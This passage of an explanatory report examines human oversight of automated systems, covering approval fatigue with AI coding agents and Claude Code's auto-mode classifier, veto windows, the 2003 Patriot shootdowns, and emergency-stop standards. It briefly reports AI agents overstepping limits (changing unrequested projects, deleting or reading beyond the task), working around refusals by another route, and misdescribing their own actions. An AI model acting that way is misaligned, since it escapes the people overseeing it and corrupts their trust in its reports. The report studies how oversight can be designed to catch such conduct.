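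The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have checked commands more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so the comparison covers only part of what makes a good reviewer. The company reported these results while explaining its decision to make the classifier the default in its own product.

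Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes, possibly for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

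The classifier does less well when an action's danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier allowed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

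Anthropic says in the same post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That seems right, because the experiment shows only that the classifier does better than people clicking through requests on someone else's project. It doesn't show how the classifier compares with a careful engineer working on her own project.

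### Approving commands or approving plans

Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of its plans. One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. A user who reads a plan to merge two customer tables and delete the old ones can see what would change and object to it.

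The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and many people who press it probably just want a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many users notice dangerous steps. To measure that, someone would have to plant such steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had asked an agent to change one project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally switches the session to auto mode, so a user who chooses it also gives up approving most of the steps.

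For the storage agent with 200 deletions a day, a sensible unit of approval might be a batch of databases that the operator could accept or refuse for the same reason, such as test databases that one team created more than a year ago. A database that someone opened last week needs its own request, because the operator would probably miss it in a long list. Any deletion outside the approved batch also needs its own request.

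### Would fewer questions help?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a simple model in which asking more can make a system less safe. A reviewer catches every dangerous request until she reaches her capacity, *C*. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent. At request number *ℓ*, it is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

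Suppose the database operator has a capacity of 50 requests. She catches every harmful deletion among the first 50, but her catch rate falls to 80 percent at the 60th request and is 20 percent from the 90th on. If a harmful deletion is equally likely to come anywhere among 200 requests, she has about a 48 percent chance of catching it.

If a filter sent her only 60 of the 200 requests and let the rest run, she would catch about 98 percent of the harmful deletions that reached her. If the filter let 10 percent of harmful deletions run, she and the filter together would stop about 88 percent. Even if the filter missed half, the company would still be slightly better off than when she reviewed everything.

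Turan's simulation used 125 example actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a simulated reviewer whose capacity was 50, 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 72 percent of all actions, compared with 39 percent when the reviewer saw every action. No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire.

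The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters even more. Anthropic's testers began at about 17 percent. If the database operator does too, asking her less often might keep her from falling to 5 percent, but it wouldn't make her a reliable safeguard.

An experiment with human participants gives another reason for doubt. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

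| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second arrangement filtered out only harmless actions, so participants still saw all seven cases of overreach. They had far fewer requests to answer than the first group but didn't block more of those cases.

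Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until an action came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

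Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, though it would have blocked no legitimate requests, because every such request was overreach. They couldn't have known that in advance, and a broad ban is hard to accept when some future request might be useful. But a rule adds protection only if it settles something before the request arrives.

It isn't clear why the third group approved so much. People with strong objections may have chosen "never" and so not received those requests, but that can't fully explain it, because the group also blocked less overall. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average and had no real consequences, so they are weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. Some of the overreach may have been welcome, since 88 percent of people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight when they were asked about every action.

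Software practitioners describe a similar mixture of care and habit. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 percent of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so designers may be able to hold their attention by keeping such requests few and easy to recognize.

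That study warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or running late. This is a good reason not to turn 50 approvals into a permanent rule automatically. The software could instead propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one colleague.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. An operator who refuses a command may be rejecting only that command, or she may mean that the agent must not reach the same result by any route. Unless she can tell the software which she means, her refusal may not prevent the harm.

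### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

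Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users move away from approving each step and rely more on their right to abort when something goes wrong. Not all the interruptions were rescues. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user stops doing the work herself, so she gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the project. She finds the agent's output harder to judge and relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that as a machine handles more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared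 for the rare case that needs her.

If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This feedback loop could arise without any developer intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired user may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead her.

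The short-term part of their argument is well supported, including by the missed conflicts in Olson and Sarter's cockpit experiment. The claim of lasting decline is less certain for coding agents, since much of the evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The increase in interruptions suggests that at least some users adapt, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

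### Five choices and what they cost

A designer who expects many requests can combine several remedies:

| Choice | What it may improve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask fewer questions | The operator's time, and her attention late in a shift | Some harmful actions run without a question |
| Ask about whole plans or batches | Her grasp of the purpose | The agent may depart from the plan, and a long list can hide an exception |
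| State effects in the request | Her ability to tell good requests from bad ones | Someone has to work out the effects, which isn't always possible in advance |
| Screen actions automatically | Detection of obvious dangers at any hour | The classifier can misread consent, and she may stop checking |
| Plant test cases | Knowledge of how much she notices | Extra work, and surveillance of the operator |

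The first approval requests to consider cutting are those for actions that someone can easily review and undo. For example, Claude Code's auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without running the classifier on them, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history.

Better requests may improve the remaining decisions more than a shorter queue would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a request describe the action plainly, show how reversible it is, give the agent's reasons, let the user modify the action, and make clear what happens if the user doesn't answer. For the storage agent, the request might read: "Delete the customer database. The sales team opened it yesterday. Nobody has tested the backup. Nothing will happen until you answer."

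The facts in that request should come from the storage system, not from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misdescribe what they have done. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The company can measure the operator's attention by planting test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It could insert two fake harmful deletions a day among the 200 real requests, with an "accept" button that deletes nothing. If she catches 36 of 40 in a month, her estimated detection rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 77 to 96 percent. She would have to catch about 300 in a row, which would take 150 working days, to show with 95 percent confidence that she misses no more than one in 100.

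The tests therefore reveal a serious problem quickly, but confirming excellent performance with them would take too long. They need to resemble real mistakes, including ones that are easy to miss, such as a deletion that also removes the backups. Otherwise the operator will learn to spot the tests instead of the mistakes. The company should also count how many harmless requests she refuses, since she could get a perfect score on the tests by refusing everything.

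Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed canaries to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that managers could use the results to rate operators' performance. If the detection rate is low even at the start of a shift, as it was for Anthropic's testers, a break won't fix it. The company should then improve the requests or stop relying on the operator to catch these mistakes.

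### What the operator answers for when a classifier decides

Suppose the company runs its storage agent in auto mode. The operator asks it to tidy up, it tries to delete the sales database, and the classifier wrongly takes her request as consent:

```
Agent
├─ doesn't try to delete it → database stays
└─ tries → Classifier
           ├─ blocks it → database stays
           └─ allows it → database goes
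```

Here the classifier takes the operator's place in the approval tree. The agent and the classifier are both counterfactually responsible for the loss, but the operator isn't, because she has no decision to make. If Jiang and Naumov are right that responsibility for artificial agents should pass to their owners and manufacturers, the company and its software suppliers are accountable for the loss.

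But the tree leaves out what happened before the session. If the operator could have denied the agent all access to the database, she could have guaranteed that the database would survive, so she too is counterfactually responsible in a tree that includes this choice. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she had reason to restrict this action in advance.

An operator who chooses auto mode is often still responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review on sensitive operations. An operator who knows this and still uses it on a database the business depends on is a little like van Inwagen's ambulance driver, whose mistake came before the call. If an administrator chose the mode and the operator couldn't change it, the question becomes whether the administrator is responsible.

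An operator may also have tried to set a limit and failed. The classifier treats an instruction such as "don't delete anything the sales team uses" as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. An operator who didn't know her instruction could disappear has a much better excuse than one who never gave an instruction.

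Going back to manual mode would put her name on every approval but might not protect the database any better. If an employer sends her 200 poorly described requests a day, knowing that people catch few of the dangerous ones, it can't reasonably treat each click as a considered decision.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent asks the user for approval again. These requests are rarer than routine ones, and the blocks give her reason to be suspicious, so fatigue is a much weaker excuse for approving one without reading it.

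## Making a veto usable in the time available

An operator with a veto has to notice the announcement, judge that something is wrong, decide that intervening is justified, and enter her refusal before the window closes. The database operator's 50 seconds included no time for deciding whether intervening was justified, because refusing a deletion does her company little harm. When a refusal disrupts other people's work or could get someone killed, this decision can be the hardest part.

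### Intervening early and intervening late

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other traffic, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Nobody had built such a system, so Dekker and Woods presented practitioners with invented incidents set in one. In the study they describe most fully, four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot gathered around a still picture of a future radar screen, with mock pages from future rule books and no strict time limit.

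In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its crew had announced a climb. The group couldn't tell how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base. They discussed four interventions, from the strongest to the weakest:

- Take control of every incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.
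- Make every pilot announce each maneuver in advance. One controller said he would be too busy to listen.
- Take control of only the leading aircraft. The controllers wouldn't know what the aircraft behind were going to do, and might steer some of them together.
- Warn the other pilots about the silent aircraft. Nobody knew what to tell them it would do.

The group agreed on none of these, and one controller ended up asking, "do we have to do anything?"

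Dekker and Woods conclude that intervention is hard to justify early and hard to carry out late. Early on, a controller doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many of them on little evidence. If she waits, she learns which ones matter, but then she has to give detailed orders while the situation is already getting worse. They doubt that experience will solve this. After a close call, controllers tend to step in earlier, but stepping in early prevents them from finding out whether it was necessary, so they may drift back to waiting.

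Six people discussing still pictures can't show how long a real controller would take or how often she would be too late. But the result is more worrying because the group had no time limit and still couldn't agree on an intervention. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, involved the same trade-offs.

This is difficult partly because the controller has to judge two things at once. Dekker and Woods use *anomaly* for a disturbance in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An *exception* is a judgment that the others involved aren't handling the situation well, or won't be able to. Converging aircraft are an anomaly, but the controller doesn't need to intervene if both pilots have seen each other and one is about to turn.

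An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound at the wrong time. If it sounds when two aircraft are ten minutes from passing too close, the controller learns little, because most of the pilots would have resolved the problem themselves. If it sounds at one minute, it is usually right, but the controller has to take over in the middle of an emergency. Moving the threshold does not solve this, because the alarm detects only that aircraft are on course to pass too close, and the controller needs to know when the pilots will not resolve it themselves.

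Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things within limits, and why, so that the operator's doubts can build gradually and she can look into a problem before she has to take over. They cite a 1976 report on an automated steel mill where supervisors couldn't see what the automation was doing. The supervisors often let problems escalate because they were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with the automation's own corrections.

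### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes and killed three people. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the system divides authority between the crew and the machine. He is an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Depending on the mode and the moment, the crew may have any of the three basic rights:

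| Mode and stage | What the crew can do | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, before launch | Authorize the engagement (approval) | The system doesn't fire |
| Automatic, before launch | Halt the engagement (veto) | The system fires |
| Either mode, after launch | Abort the missile in flight (abort) | The missile flies on |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. Hawley complains that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the system's decision process. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using this mode, but success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led the Army to trust the mode.

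The first plane was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

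The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered models from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.

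These accounts don't make clear whether the crew had a right of approval or a veto. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile themselves, which suggests approval, while Hawley blames both shootdowns on the use of automatic mode. In either case the crew could have saved the Tornado, but on their screen the aircraft looked the same as an attack. In Dekker and Woods's terms, the display showed an anomaly in the sky but gave the crew almost no way to recognize the exception, that the computer had misclassified the aircraft.

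The Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Waiting could also have killed them if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

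After this, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't shoot until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This improvised arrangement gave them something close to an approval right.

FlightGlobal (2004) dates the second shootdown to April 2. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Once the order had removed the safeguard that kept the system from firing, the only control left was to abort the missile in flight.

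An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor, judging that he had enough evidence at the time. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. Hawley had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness. But even if the evidence was available, the officer would have had to find it, recognize that the missile on his screen didn't exist and send the abort command while the interceptor was in flight.

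### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped every one. But there were also about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If transponders had failed on only one flight in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would have given no reply to an identification query. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence of an enemy, and the board noted that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises.

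Patriot made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly planes, so nearly one in five was a mistake. Two friendly planes in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, but the rate per engagement is more relevant to an operator with a veto, because her job begins after the system has picked a target. No crew could have known that rate in advance, but "trust the system" was poor advice for someone deciding whether to veto.

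The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification system, sharing more information between air defense units and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the transponder could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added an identification check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Most of these measures would help a crew before it had a decision to make. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, argues more generally that design choices largely determine the conditions for meaningful oversight before a weapon enters service.

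Commanders can improve or worsen those conditions afterward. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so this rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the machine's classifications. But in 2017 he reported that training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

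### The current US definition of supervision

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. The 2012 version of the directive called these weapons "human-supervised".

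The definition covers both veto and abort. It depends on the point of no return but sets no minimum time, and it describes what the designers intended rather than what operators manage to do. Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify because its crew can halt a launch or abort a missile, although neither power prevented the F/A-18 from being shot down.

Other parts of the directive address the problem more directly. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready badly needed to know this. The armed services must also certify operators' training and test weapons under realistic conditions. But supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review required for most other autonomous weapons, provided they target objects,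 not people. The exemption makes sense for urgent defenses, but it covers the cases in which operators are likely to have the least time.

This text may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, reports that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Its example of the Altius drone also shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on a category alone. The manufacturer, Anduril, has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", which roughly means supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision on each target. The operator reportedly had to approve each target, although the drone could have operated without that approval.

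### Setting the window

A designer should begin by measuring how long people take to refuse, from the announcement until the system accepts the refusal. The trials should come without warning, during ordinary work and at the worst times of the shift. An Army general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a test on volunteers who are waiting for the signal leaves out the boredom. Some announcements should be harmless, so that the operator has to judge each one, and some should be ambiguous enough to make her hesitate. If the system doesn't exist yet, the designer can use invented incidents, as Dekker and Woods did, but should time the responses.

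The window should fit the slow responses, not the average one. Suppose the storage company announces 100 harmful deletions in trials. Its operators refuse 95 of them, taking 54 seconds on average, and never notice the other five:

| Veto window | Harmful deletions refused in time | Harmful deletions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 80 |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 30 |
| 120 seconds | 90 | 10 |
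| 180 seconds | 95 | 5 |

A 60-second veto window is longer than the average response time, but 30 deletions still go through. Tripling the window to 180 seconds would prevent 25 of them. No window length would prevent the other five, so the company would need a louder alert, a second person or a different default when nobody responds.

The number of trials matters too, because slow responses are rare and a short series may not include any. If operators refuse in all of 59 independent trials and the company sets the window at the slowest response time, it can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of refusals under the same conditions will arrive in time. With 20 trials, its confidence would be 64 percent.

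Sometimes the process can't wait that long. The designer can then try to announce the action earlier or give the operator her evidence sooner. If the action can safely wait, a "hold" button that stops the countdown for a few minutes eases the dilemma of whether to intervene early or late, because a short delay needs much less justification than a refusal. A hold wouldn't work for an incoming missile or a converging aircraft.

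What the system does by default when the operator doesn't respond should depend on the harm that wrong and late actions would cause. A designer may want different defaults for different cases, such as firing automatically at ballistic missiles but asking first about everything else, but then a misclassification can also remove the safeguard that would let the operator stop the mistake. The F/A-18 shows this weakness, since the machine had classified it as a ballistic missile. The display should therefore show the current default at all times, and no command that sounds like preparation should change it.

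Finally, operators need to rehearse refusing. Hawley reports that Patriot training before the war rewarded crews for carrying out drills correctly, which taught them to complete engagements rather than question them. Better exercises would mix real threats with false ones, include unscripted situations, and count both attacks on false threats and failures to engage real ones. The exercises should also establish what evidence is enough to refuse, so that operators don't have to work it out during the countdown.

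### Signs that a veto exists only on paper

The most obvious warning sign is a record with no refusals, but its significance depends on how many refusals to expect. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong and a good operator would catch 90 percent of the wrong ones. That operator would still have about a 16 percent chance of refusing nothing in 200 proposals, so a record that short proves little. Over 1,000 proposals, the chance falls to roughly one in 8,000, so a record with no refusals suggests that either the machine is much better than anyone thought or the operator isn't really checking.

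Other signs can appear much sooner:

- The window is shorter than the quickest refusal in a realistic trial.
- The operator can't say, without looking it up, what the system will do if she stays silent.
- She needs information from a person or a data link that is often unavailable.
- Her refusals regularly arrive after the action has started.
- Nobody can name a situation in which she would be right to refuse.

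Penalties for refusing are harder to spot because they are often informal. An operator may have to write a report each time she stops the machine but not when she lets it run, or her bonus may depend on how much work gets through. Dekker and Woods's controllers worried about slowing traffic even with no manager in the room. An assessor can ask what happened to the last person who refused an action that turned out to be harmless. If she got into trouble, her colleagues probably know.

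An organization can also punish operators for not using a veto it trained them not to use. The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system, and its board later recommended a reprimand for an officer who hadn't stopped it.

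## Building an emergency stop for machines and collaborative robots

An emergency stop button gives an operator the right to stop a machine that is already moving. Engineers have probably developed this right further than any other form of abort authority, and their rules rely surprisingly little on the operator. The rules first address what happens to the machine's power, because a machine can stop in more than one way.

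### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). IEC (2026) lists the 2016 text with a 2021 amendment as the current version.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
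|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, then cuts it | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop and keeps it | On | No |

The industrial controls maker Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. Once the power is cut, the moving parts coast until friction or a mechanical brake stops them. Many modern motor drives have safety functions that match the stop categories. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates "safe torque off" with category 0 and "safe stop 1" with category 1.

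An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks, according to JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual that restates the standard. Category 2 would leave the motors live, so a software fault or a stray signal could set them moving while someone was reaching in to free a colleague.

A small, level conveyor belt suits category 0 because it has little momentum and friction stops it almost immediately. A large circular saw suits category 1 because its blade might spin for a minute if the motor loses power, but stop in a few seconds if the motor brakes it.

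Category 0 would be dangerous for a scrapyard crane that lifts cars with an electromagnet, because cutting all the power would drop the car. Hydraulic machines can have a similar problem. The US workplace safety agency OSHA warns that a robot arm may fall on a worker if a ruptured line loses pressure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires designers to prevent moving parts and anything the machine is holding from falling or flying off. The crane's emergency stop therefore has to halt the hoist while the magnet keeps holding the car.

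The Machinery Regulation also requires a normal stop, which brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy to its actuators. If production needs a stop that keeps the actuators powered, for example while a robot waits for its next part, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. This "operational stop" is close to stop category 2.

### What the button has to do

The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), which ISO confirmed in December 2020, according to the standards catalog Genorma. Its central requirements are that the stop takes priority over other functions, stays engaged until it is reset, and is within people's reach, and that resetting it doesn't restart the machine. The Machinery Regulation makes much the same requirements law.

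Priority means the emergency stop button works in every operating mode, including maintenance modes that disable other safeguards. On a machine with several control panels, using one panel locks the others, but their stop buttons keep working. The pilots at Nagoya had no equally obvious way to override their autopilot.

Once someone presses the button, the stop command must stay in effect until someone deliberately releases the button. The button must also be unable to lock in the pressed position without sending the command, because people who saw it locked would believe the machine was safe. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the standard for latching emergency stop buttons, includes a revised test for the latch.

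Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only permit a restart that someone then orders separately. Without this rule, a worker who thought the emergency was over could twist the button free and start a press with a colleague's arm inside it. Software agents often lack anything like a latch to keep them stopped. After being refused several times, one practitioner's coding agent found another way to continue.

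An emergency stop button has to be easy to see, recognize and reach. Designers must normally place controls outside the danger zone, but they may put an emergency stop inside it, where the person in danger can use it. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* recommends a button wherever somebody might need one. One button may also have to stop several machines. If a robot feeds a conveyor that carries parts into a cutter, stopping only the robot could leave the cutter running.

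A press that halts on someone's hand may hold it there, so the Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger further movements, such as opening the press's jaws, or to let someone trigger them. The regulation exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines, as well as machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk, perhaps because it wouldn't stop them any sooner than the normal control does.

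### Stops that sensors trigger

Much of the protection around a robot works without anyone pressing a button. A protective stop begins when a sensor detects a person, for example when a hand breaks a light curtain's beams or a foot lands on a pressure-sensitive mat. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an emergency stop that is independent of it.

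| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person | Usually a sensor |
| Stop category | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2, depending on the risk |
| Restart | Someone releases the button, then starts the machine | Sometimes automatic, if this creates no hazard |

A light curtain is useful only if the machine becomes safe before the person reaches it, so the curtain has to stand far enough away. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, is the current standard for working out this separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

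S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimeters, which must be at least 100.
- K is the speed of approach. It is 2,000 millimeters per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for a person walking.
- T is the time in seconds from the sensor's detection of the person until the danger has passed.
- D<sub>DS</sub> is how far part of the body can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that it covers reaching over, through and under the beams.
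- Z is any supplementary distance that the application requires.

The designer first calculates S with the higher speed. If S is more than 500 millimeters, she may recalculate it with the walking speed, but she must then use an S of at least 500 millimeters.

Suppose a light curtain guards the opening to a robot cell. The curtain and the controls take 0.05 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.30 seconds to stop, so T is 0.35 seconds. Suppose also that D<sub>DS</sub> is 100 millimeters and Z is 50 millimeters, though real values depend on the equipment and the layout.

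With the higher speed, S is (2,000 × 0.35) + 100 + 50, or 850 millimeters. Because this is more than 500 millimeters, the designer may use the walking speed instead, which gives (1,600 × 0.35) + 100 + 50, or 710 millimeters. The curtain must therefore stand at least 710 millimeters from the nearest point the arm can reach.

Other stopping times give different distances with the same allowances:

| Total time, T | S at 2,000 mm/s | S at 1,600 mm/s | Distance required |
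|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 450 mm | Not permitted | 450 mm |
| 0.20 s | 550 mm | 470 mm | 500 mm |
| 0.35 s | 850 mm | 710 mm | 710 mm |
| 0.45 s | 1,050 mm | 870 mm | 870 mm |

If the arm's brakes wear until it takes a tenth of a second longer to stop, a curtain that was correctly placed at 710 millimeters is now 160 millimeters too close, even though it still detects every hand. An assessor therefore needs a recent measurement of the stopping time as well as a working sensor. Calculations for older installations may use the letter C for the reaching distance, as the previous edition did.

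The standard does not cover running, jumping, falling, or children under 14. A worker running at three meters per second would take about 0.19 seconds to cover the 560 millimeters left after the allowances, and would do so well before the arm stopped. If people are likely to run near the cell, a fence is safer than a light curtain at this distance.

### Robots that work beside people

A fence or a fixed light curtain isn't practical if a worker has to hand parts to the robot all day. OSHA calls an application collaborative if its designers intend the robot to interact directly with workers. The word describes the application as a whole because a small, light arm that could barely bruise anyone on its own can still be dangerous if it holds a knife.

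In 2016, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* set out four methods for collaborative operation: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and limits on power and force. The 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporate this material and use the term "monitored standstill" for when a robot stays powered but motionless.

In a cell that uses monitored standstill, the robot stops before a worker enters the shared area. Its motors stay powered, so it can hold a heavy part in position while she fits a screw. A safety system monitors the arm and cuts the power if the arm moves. When she leaves, the robot can resume without a restart command. This saves time, but it makes detecting her exit correctly as important as detecting her entry.

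Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot can keep moving while a person is nearby. Sensors track the person's position, and the robot slows down, changes its path or stops so that the distance between them never becomes too short. The required distance varies because it also depends on the robot's own movement.

Suppose an arm is moving toward a worker at one meter per second while she walks toward it at 1.6. Its controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and it then brakes steadily for 0.25 seconds. In those 0.35 seconds, she covers 56 centimeters and the arm covers 22.5. With the same 15 centimeters of allowances as before, they need to be about 94 centimeters apart when the sensors detect the problem.

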